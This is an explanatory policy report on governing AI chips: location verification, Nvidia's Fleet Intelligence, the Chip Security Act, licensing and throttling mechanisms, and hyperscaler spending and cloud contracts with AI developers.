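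A slow or missing reply proves very little, because the chip may be in China or it may be in the right place behind a congested network. An operator can also add delay on purpose, which enlarges the circle of possible locations but can't make a distant chip appear close. A useful rule would therefore require the owner to produce a fast enough reply, and require an inspection if none came.

A chip could appear closer than it is only if its signals took a faster route than the calculation assumes. Signals travel about one and a half times as fast through air as through fibre, so a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip could be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A cautious verifier could use that limit and place its landmarks closer together.

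The equipment is a more serious weakness. Someone who controlled a landmark could falsify its measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's key could have another machine in the approved country answer for it. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

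The method also can't locate chips that are still in boxes. Installation has typically taken weeks or months after delivery, and a chip that disappears in that time will never have responded to a location check. The method would not have helped during the 2024 visit to Megaspeed, when the worry was about equipment that nobody had yet unpacked. With a registry, it could at least have flagged a possible problem later, when chips that should have been running did not respond.

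Checking chips' locations this way would cost little. IAPS estimates that the software for the chips would cost less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia's datacenter business took in more than the higher figure every 20 minutes in the quarter to October 2026. IAPS has done more than any other organisation to promote the idea, and its estimates leave out the staff needed to investigate failed checks. But even at ten times the estimated cost, the measurements would be cheap compared with what they protect.

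Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the technique has already been tried on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks. Google also tracks the location of the AI chips in its own datacenters for security, according to two people with knowledge of its operations who spoke to Reuters in Bangkok Post's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. Google has no reason to deceive its own tracking system, but a system for export controls has to work even when the owner of the chips wants it to fail. Nobody has tested one on a large scale under those conditions.

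### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had long said that it couldn't track its chips after selling them. In December 2025 it disclosed that it was building software that could estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

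Datacenter operators install a small open-source program on their servers. It sends data such as temperature, power use and software versions to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the chips can also attest to their identity and configuration, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia can't use the program to switch a chip off.

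The software appeals to most operators as a maintenance tool because it can find overheating machines and wasted capacity. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a voluntary tool was unlikely to stop smuggling because anyone with something to hide could decline to install it.

Nvidia has since used its power over scarce chips to make some customers accept Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join it to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Then, on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, so that BIS could check which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. No law required Nvidia to do this, though Huang was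 due to appear before Congress that week.

The Fleet Intelligence software covered more than 100,000 datacenter chips at the time of the announcement, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia ships the equivalent of millions of H100s every quarter, so even if each monitored chip is equivalent to several H100s, the software covers a small part of what Nvidia has sold.

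The new rule also has gaps. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing, and TecnoAndroid found no start date or description of how Nvidia would determine the chips' location during an audit. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery still has a strong reason to comply, but a front company that plans to resell its chips and close down doesn't.

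A compliant neocloud may also be renting its chips to a customer in China over the internet. Fleet Intelligence could correctly report that the chips were in Malaysia, but the cloud provider would have to find out who was using them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced AI chips before they leave the United States. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they got credible information that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be. The Commerce Department would study further safeguards, which could eventually include checks on who has access to a chip.

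The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate later included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version the two chambers had negotiated, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defence package, which it has done every year for half a century.

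The Act allows inspections of datacenters and sworn declarations from companies as alternatives to signal delay, Infobae reports, citing MIT Technology Review. An early redraft from the House Rules Committee similarly loosened the wording, requiring chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms instead of "outfitted with" them. A company could therefore comply without changing the chip. But if BIS accepted sworn declarations alone, the law would add little to the sales paperwork that smugglers already get around.

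Signal checks are the hardest of the three options to evade, according to MIT Technology Review. They were also the cheapest in a September 2026 comparison by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is plausible because an inspector has to travel to every site, whereas one landmark can check many chips. The comparison is more useful than the IAPS estimate for choosing between the Act's options, since a cheap method can still cost more than its alternatives.

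The chip industry has opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade groups in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026).

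Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had in effect said "yes, of course we can do it" in technical discussions, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account, and he wants the bill to pass. His account does fit Nvidia's public conduct, since the company has built a tool that can report which country a chip is in. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

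The association's objection is therefore weakest where it calls location verification infeasible. Calling it untested is fairer, because the H100 trial and Fleet Intelligence both relied on operators who cooperated. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. IAPS thinks a software update could take as little as six months, but a change to the chip's design usually takes two to three years, and chips that customers already have could get only the software update.

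Opponents also worry that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to an American company or government. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* presents the case of another trade association, ITI, which objects especially to language that might lead to checks on what customers are computing. The Townhall column, by a former congressman, compares the bill with the 1998 law that put commercial satellites under weapons export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded to that law by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way.

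The satellite example is a reasonable warning about what strict rules can do over a decade or more. The column also cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, but this evidence is less relevant because Huawei gained those sales while the US government was restricting American chips there. For now, few of the buyers who are allowed to have Nvidia's chips could get enough chips elsewhere to replace them. A tracking requirement would be riskier for American companies if the shortage ended and Huawei had chips to spare for export.

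If the bill passes, BIS will learn of some diversions sooner, but it will still need people to investigate them. The Act gives BIS no means of disabling a chip. Foster plans to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027. The location requirement applies only to exports, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, such as those at Anthropic's Indiana campus or in the Colossus 1 datacenter in Memphis.

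## Restricting what a chip can do

A chip that fails a location check still works. To stop or limit it after the sale, a designer would have to build that ability into the chip or its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The simplest limit is a lower speed. More ambitious designs would restrict which other chips the chip can work with, require a licence that expires, or add a second processor that enforces agreed rules.

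### Slower chips

US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 8,000, and so does a chip that can do 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

When a designer slows a chip for export, it fixes the speed before the sale, and the government decides once whether to allow the export. The chip itself runs no checks, and nobody can tighten the limit after the sale.

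Chip designers aim just below whatever threshold the government sets. After the United States introduced export controls in October 2022, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the A100's 600. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. BIS rewrote the thresholds a year after setting them, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

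The US government has since loosened the rules. In January 2026 BIS began to consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the American frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that exporters must certify that the sales won't materially delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users. Eastland reports that Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

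Congress may now set export limits by chip speed in law, as its leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would set two speed thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Chips above the lower one would need an export licence, and chips above the higher one couldn't go to countries of concern.

Engineers could also make a chip that slows down only when triggered. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran AI workloads. Cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and the slowdown stabilized in well under a millisecond. Shrinking the chip's shared cache, a small fast memory, slowed the reading of a prompt but hardly affected the writing of an answer,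 while adding delay to the cache mainly slowed the writing. The simulations covered finished models, so they provide little evidence about training. The trigger could come from a detector on the chip itself, which would require better ways of interpreting what a model is doing, or from a trusted outside authority, whose signal someone might try to block.

### Limits on connections between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to the model's internal numbers. Chips that run a trained model to answer questions need to send out much less data. To hinder training while still allowing this use, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else.

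Suppose the outside link carries one gigabyte a second. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so the link could carry more than 150,000 answers a second. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion internal numbers, at two bytes each, is 2,000 gigabytes and would take 33 minutes to send. Ten thousand such exchanges would take about 230 days.

In one version, a regulator or manufacturer approves the list of chips in a group. Each chip checks whether the chip at the other end of a link is on the list. If it isn't, the link runs at the slow speed, but both chips keep working.

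Training methods that need less communication make this limit less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones. Nobody has worked out what link speed would prevent frontier training and still permit other scientific computing. The limit would also do little to restrain AI research agents, because running them is inference rather than training.

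### Licences that run out

An operating licence makes a chip depend on a key that someone must periodically renew. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares the licence to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives the most concrete design for existing chips. A regulator keeps a secret signing key. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The chip's owner applies for a licence and receives a small signed file that allows one particular chip to run for 10^15 clock cycles, the basic ticks that pace its work. Then:

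1. The chip checks the signature, its own identity number and whether it has used this licence before.
2. If everything is in order, it records the licence as used and adds 10^15 cycles to its allowance.
3. It subtracts one from the allowance for every cycle it runs.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, it stops and looks for a new licence.

At 1.5 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts about 7.7 days of continuous work. After five days, the chip has used 6.5 × 10^14 cycles and has 2.7 days left. A datacenter with 100,000 chips would need about 13,000 new licences a day, which software could easily request and install.

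*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers letting a chip that fails a check run at reduced capacity, as an alternative to stopping it completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. Those 100,000 chips would then have the computing power of 1,000.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable way to turn off a chip remotely is to give it a licence that expires and then refuse to renew it. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, and so could block any command to switch off. A regulator that refuses renewal still has to wait for the existing licence to run out.

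*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a way to pause AI development. If renewal dates were spread evenly, refusing renewals would stop half the chips in about four days with 7.7-day licences, or in three months with six-month licences. The drawback of short licences is that a long enough failure at the licensing office would also halt compliant datacenters.

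Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, favours six months. In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), he described a chip that would check a trusted internal clock at startup and refuse to start without a valid licence. His version limits time rather than the amount of computation, but a chip already running could continue until its next restart.

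Reuters reported that month that Foster originally wanted one bill to cover both location checks and licensing, although licensing would be technically harder. The Chip Security Act as introduced included only a study of licensing. Infobae reports that Foster now plans to propose a separate requirement in 2027 that every advanced chip verify its licence before connecting.

Foster wants to do more than prevent smuggling. He expects operators of large datacenters to have to report what they are doing, and a renewal every six months would let governments enforce that duty. His example was Elon Musk deciding he no longer had to report. Such a law would apply to American companies' chips at home as well as to exports.

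### Who holds the signing key

*Resourced Authority* (2026) emphasises that whoever holds the signing key decides which chips may run. If Nvidia held it, a neocloud that had already paid for its chips would still need Nvidia's permission to use them, and so would a lender that repossessed them. Petrie thinks chip makers should probably not decide on licences, because they would want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. If the Commerce Department held the key, it could shut down hardware it had approved for export years before.

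Foster would divide the key among six countries in the chip supply chain, so that any four could issue a licence. If k of n holders must agree to issue a licence, any n − k + 1 of them can block it.

| Arrangement | Holders needed to issue a licence | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of six | 1 | 6 |
| Any four of six | 4 | 3 |
| All six | 6 | 1 |

Under Foster's arrangement, no single government could stop the world's chips, but three together could. If all six had to agree, each would have a veto, and the loss of one holder would prevent any further renewals. Foster raises this danger about Taiwan, whose government might not survive a war.

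### Rules enforced inside a sealed unit

Operating licences can only turn a chip on or off, or limit how much it runs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would let a chip distinguish between kinds of work. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would inspect all data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world.

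Suppose several governments agree to limit the computation used to train any one model. They sign a rule setting the limit, and each guarantee processor checks the signatures before installing the rule. The processors then keep signed records of the work each chip has contributed to a model. If the next operation would take the model over the limit, they block that operation but let the chips continue other work. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the unit's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

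The guarantee processor could also require new firmware every three months or so. An owner who didn't install it would either lose the use of the chip or keep only a baseline set of permissions, which Petrie and colleagues liken to a bill of rights. The baseline might always allow small groups of chips to run, for example. But nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so any mistake in it might be permanent.

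FlexHEGs couldn't detect what people did with the results. A program that searches for security flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

The original *flexHEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the functions into new chips, adding hardware to existing ones, or changing only the firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that engineers could design and test one add-on version in less than two years.

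### What exists and how fast it could spread

| Limit | State of development |
|---|---|
| Slower chips for export | On sale since 2022 |
| Paid unlocking of processor features (Intel On Demand) | Sold commercially |
| Signed firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions | In Nvidia's H100 by 2024 |
| Slowing a chip while it runs | Simulated in July 2026 |
| Operating licences for AI chips | Firmware design published in April 2024 |
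| FlexHEGs | Proposed in 2024, with detailed designs in 2025 |
| Approved groups of connected chips | Concept only |

In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches and on-chip metering as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Even so, four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, and five include limits on connections.

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the necessary hardware secure enough. If they started in January 2027, the first chips with the feature would go on sale between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. The feature would then spread as new chips were added to the existing stock. The table shows the share of the world's computing power that would have the feature if every new chip included it and no old chip wore out. The last column assumes that each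 year's deliveries stay at two thirds of the stock at the start of that year, as in 2025.

| Years after the first sales | Stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year | Yearly deliveries stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 91% | 57% |
| 3 | 97% | 67% |

At the recent growth rate, the new feature would reach about nine tenths of computing power sometime between mid-2030 and the end of 2032. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take four years to become widespread, which seems slow unless growth falls sharply. A deliberate slowdown in chip production would cause such a fall, and so delay the replacement of unrestricted chips.

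*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would remain in use outside any hardware scheme for a long transition. If growth continued at 3.3-fold a year until mid-2028, the world would then have about 400 million H100-equivalents without the feature, some 20 times the total sold by the end of 2025. These chips would soon be a small share of the world's total, and a licensing rule that started in mid-2028 might restrain the largest new projects, but it couldn't keep anyone from getting today's AI capabilities.

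Firmware could spread much faster. Petrie estimates that chip companies could deliver licensing to new and existing chips within 12 months, and public documents suggest that the H100 has the main security features that licensing needs. Owners would have to install the update, though. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases. Nvidia has already used access to scarce chips to get neoclouds to install its Fleet Intelligence software, so favourable treatment could work well as an incentive for customers who expect to buy more.

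### The dispute over shut-off and hidden access

Nvidia opposes any remote shut-off. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' communications. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber accepts optional software that the user controls, but regards a hardwired off-switch as a permanent flaw.

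The Clipper comparison is a weaker objection to a published licensing scheme than to a secret backdoor. CNAS argues that licences require neither secret monitoring nor hidden access, and Petrie's chip never has to accept a command from outside. But Reber's warning about a single point of failure still applies to the signing key. A thief who obtained it could license any chip, and if every copy were destroyed, all the chips would eventually stop working. Several key holders, secure backups and different keys for different batches of chips would reduce both risks.

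Physical security is a harder problem. CNAS notes that the makers of commercial security features don't usually design them to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, which a smuggler's customer might be. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes spreading thousands of small licence checkers through each chip, with each checker controlling something the chip needs. Ten thousand checkers of 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks a realistic standard is hardware that clearly shows when someone has tampered with it. That would suit datacenters that inspectors can visit, but it would do little about chips in unknown locations.

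China's government has complained that such controls may already exist. In summer 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to *Nvidia warns of disaster*. Nvidia denied it, but would find that much harder under Foster's plan, since the chips would depend on foreign permission. An open design could show Chinese buyers that the chip did nothing else, but it wouldn't make them trust the countries that held the key.

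Other foreign buyers might also turn away from American technology, a risk that Transformer raises even about location checks. Supporters answer that built-in controls could also open markets. CNAS (2024) proposed exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would allow larger exports of chips with a "High Security" certificate. These proposals could appeal to a designer whose sales the government would otherwise block, but they offer much less to one that can already sell everything it makes, as Nvidia can during the shortage.

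Governments could also abuse the power to stop chips, for instance by shutting down a political opponent's datacenter or threatening an ally's industry. Foster himself says other democracies wouldn't accept an American president deciding alone who may run AI chips. Shared keys and guaranteed baseline permissions would limit that power, but governments could still misuse it together. Petrie and colleagues also describe FlexHEGs that would only verify claims about a chip's work. These would give governments no new way to stop a chip, so anyone enforcing a slowdown would have to penalise the chip's owner instead.

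## Cloud companies' spending and the datacenter buildout

The chip owners that governments would have to penalise are mostly hyperscalers, which pay for most new AI datacenters. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Capex is spending on things that last for years, which for these companies are now mostly chips, servers and datacenters.

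### From a budget to working chips

A hyperscaler starts by forecasting how much computing its customers and its own products will need. It then finds a site with enough electricity, builds or leases a datacenter, orders chips, installs them and assigns them to users. These stages overlap because the building would sit empty for months if the company waited until it was finished to order chips.

| Stage | Usual time | What the company can still change |
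|---|---|---|
| Forecast and budget | Revised every quarter | Almost everything |
| Site, permits and grid connection | One to five years, sometimes more | It can delay or sell the site, but may lose deposits |
| Construction or lease | One to three years | It can pause its own construction, but can't easily leave a signed lease |
| Chip orders | Several months to over a year | It can order fewer chips until it signs a binding commitment |
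| Installation | Weeks to three months | It can send the chips to another site |
| Use | Three to six years | It can move chips between users, within its contracts |

Companies don't publish standard timings, and the ranges for power, construction and chip orders are rough rules of thumb. AI developers commit to capacity fairly late in the process. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so the building is often already under construction. Companies have shortened the installation stage the most. In the year to June, Microsoft nearly halved the time between the arrival of new AI chips and their first use at its largest locations (Microsoft, 2026).

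Cloud companies also make their most expensive purchase, the computing equipment, late in the buildout. About two thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion capex in the second quarter went to short-lived equipment, mainly AI chips and general-purpose processors. Amy Hood, its finance chief, told investors that Microsoft could slow those purchases if demand changed, and that it could also change the timing of much of its construction.

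Suppose a datacenter costs $30 billion: $10 billion for the land, building and power supply, and $20 billion for chips and other equipment. A company that changed its mind a year before opening might have spent most of the $10 billion but very little of the $20 billion. It could leave the building empty and install the equipment later.

Hood's argument is less convincing for equipment that a company has already promised to buy. At the end of September, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. Those commitments cover several years and include energy as well as equipment. Alphabet had another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that hadn't started. At the end of June, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of signed datacenter leases that hadn't started, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep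 flowing from AI, shares rise* (2026).

### What the companies spend

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
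| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $208.8 billion | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The Amazon figure comes from CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Fitzgerald's total is slightly higher because he includes equipment Amazon acquired through leases. Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses and other parts of its retail business, and he puts the cloud division's share at $51.1 billion.

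Microsoft has lowered its capex forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to $170 billion, but it has cut very little actual investment. In July it began to spread the cost of datacenters over 25 years instead of 15. This lowered the forecast by $15 billion because, under accounting rules, more of its future leases become operating leases, which don't count as capex. Microsoft cut the other $5 billion in October because outside companies were late delivering computing capacity.

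Meta's capex figures also leave out some construction. Meta owns 20% of joint ventures that are building datacenters in Louisiana and Texas for an expected $41 billion, and it will start leasing the sites in 2028 and 2029. According to LionTree's notes on Meta's venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, construction costs don't count as Meta's capex once the venture exists. Meta records even its 20% share elsewhere in its accounts.

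Higher prices, by contrast, raise capex without adding computing power. Microsoft told investors that higher component prices had contributed to its spending, and memory contract prices rose about 2.5-fold in the second and third quarters of 2026. The 84% growth in spending is therefore a poor measure of how much faster the companies are adding compute.

None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Bank of America thinks hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24 (2026). That would be nearly 60% above the four companies' forecasts for 2026, though the bank may be counting more companies. LaC News24's figures may also be unreliable, because it puts Meta's 2026 capex at about $150 billion, which is above Meta's own range.

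Until recently these companies could pay for their datacenters from profits. Amazon (2026) reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion in a year. Martin (2026) reported in *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter and that Meta's was also negative. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over.

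Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have borrowed to make up the difference. They issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Bank of America's forecast implies a cash shortfall of only about $163 billion that year. The two banks may be counting different companies, or Goldman may expect some of the borrowed money to go to shareholders.

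Investors have objected to the spending but haven't yet slowed the largest companies. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, erasing $500 billion of market value, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Alphabet still kept its spending plans.

Oracle is so far the clearest case of lenders limiting a cloud company's growth. In June the rating agency S&P Global lowered its credit rating to one notch above junk (many funds can't buy junk-rated bonds), according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). In October Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through its fiscal year 2030. It expects its capex to peak this fiscal year and next, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending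 fears*.

### Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of this spending serves two customers who sign contracts years in advance. The table gives the latest known terms of their main contracts with large cloud companies. OpenAI and Microsoft announced the terms of their contract in October 2025, and the terms of OpenAI's contract with Oracle come from press reports in September 2025.

| Cloud and developer | Size | Term | Cloud's investment in the developer | Exclusive rights |
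|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $250 billion | Not announced | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 | Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute |
| Oracle and OpenAI | About $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | None announced | None known |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $13 billion invested, with the stake capped at 12% | None known |
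| Google and Anthropic | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Up to $40 billion pledged | None known |

Exclusive deals between cloud providers and AI developers have mostly ended. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, but Amazon now sells OpenAI's newest models through its cloud service and signed a further agreement with OpenAI in autumn 2026. Anthropic names eight partners in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The remaining exclusive arrangements can favour the developer. For example, Amazon built its Indiana campus solely for Anthropic.

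Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google are take-or-pay. If Anthropic used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe the remaining $20 billion of its $110 billion commitment. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

Some of Amazon's funding for Anthropic also depends on growth. Amazon has invested $13 billion and can invest another $20 billion. It has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in installments of $5 billion. Anthropic receives each installment when it reaches a set amount of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Explained*. Google's pledge depends on performance milestones, according to Catenaa. If Anthropic decided to grow more slowly, it could lose some of this money while still owing the minimum payments.

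Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to about $807 billion. The lower figure comes from a confidential September version of the prospectus. About 80% of that amount was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up the deals in the public version from a month later, including newer contracts, maximum amounts and estimates. Anthropic left its own total blank. The higher range is a reasonable guide to what Anthropic may spend, but much of that isn't yet a fixed obligation.

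### Who has the upper hand

While computing power is scarce, a cloud company can find a new customer much faster than an AI developer can find a new supplier. Microsoft says paying customers use its new capacity almost as soon as it is ready. A developer that lost a large supplier could rent some chips at short notice, but Anthropic says that this usually costs more and that it has to book capacity at the scale it needs a year or more ahead. Anthropic's right to leave if Amazon broke their contract would therefore be of little use at first.

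But the contract does restrain Amazon. If Amazon withheld promised capacity, Anthropic could stop making its minimum payments, and Amazon would lose a customer worth at least $110 billion. A cloud company that wanted to slow a developer could more easily refuse to sell it new capacity than take back capacity it had already sold.

Anthropic has much weaker protection in its deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI and is a direct competitor. The deal has grown well beyond the original Colossus 1 agreement, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, due in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could then take back a very large block of chips in about a quarter of the time Anthropic usually allows for buying new capacity.

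The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. Anthropic earned 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the same companies invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and build competing models. Anthropic warns investors that these roles give the companies incentives that may not match its own.

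Amazon's stake gives it comparatively little control, because the shares carry no votes and Amazon has no board seat or observer. Its influence comes from the chips and the sales channel.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud companies by leasing chips directly. It has agreed to pay about $161.2 billion in rent for TPU equipment under five-year leases with Broadcom. Neither side can cancel the leases unless the other defaults. Anthropic would still need somewhere with power to run the chips, but a cloud company couldn't assign them to another customer.

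Cloud companies depend on AI developers to very different degrees. Amazon's contract with Anthropic averages $11 billion a year, about 6% of the Amazon cloud division's current annual revenue of $184 billion.

Microsoft relies more on OpenAI for its future revenue than for its present revenue. At the end of June 2026, its commercial customers had contracted to pay it $678 billion, which was 84% more than a year earlier, but only 25% more if OpenAI is left out. The total a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. Even if OpenAI had accounted for none of that, the other customers' contracts would have grown to only about $461 billion, so OpenAI accounts for at least $217 billion, or about a third of the current total. Yet companies that develop frontier models provided only a little over a tenth of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June.

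Oracle is in the most difficult position. Its reported contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue of $57 billion in fiscal 2025. Oracle has to build the datacenters before it can collect most of that money, and its credit rating gives it little room to absorb late payments. OpenAI couldn't easily move so much work elsewhere during a shortage, but Oracle would have more to lose from a dispute.

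Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company was willing to walk away from business that was too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Microsoft can do that because it has many other customers and its own products. AI developers would gain leverage if computing power became plentiful, since they could then find another supplier more easily than a cloud company could fill an empty datacenter.

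### Power and late deliveries

Cloud companies choose how much to spend, but when they get the compute often depends on others. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion. Microsoft's Amy Hood blamed late deliveries under contracts to rent AI chips from outside providers, and said the delays moved some capacity into the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026). A bigger budget wouldn't have helped, because Microsoft already had the cash and the customers.

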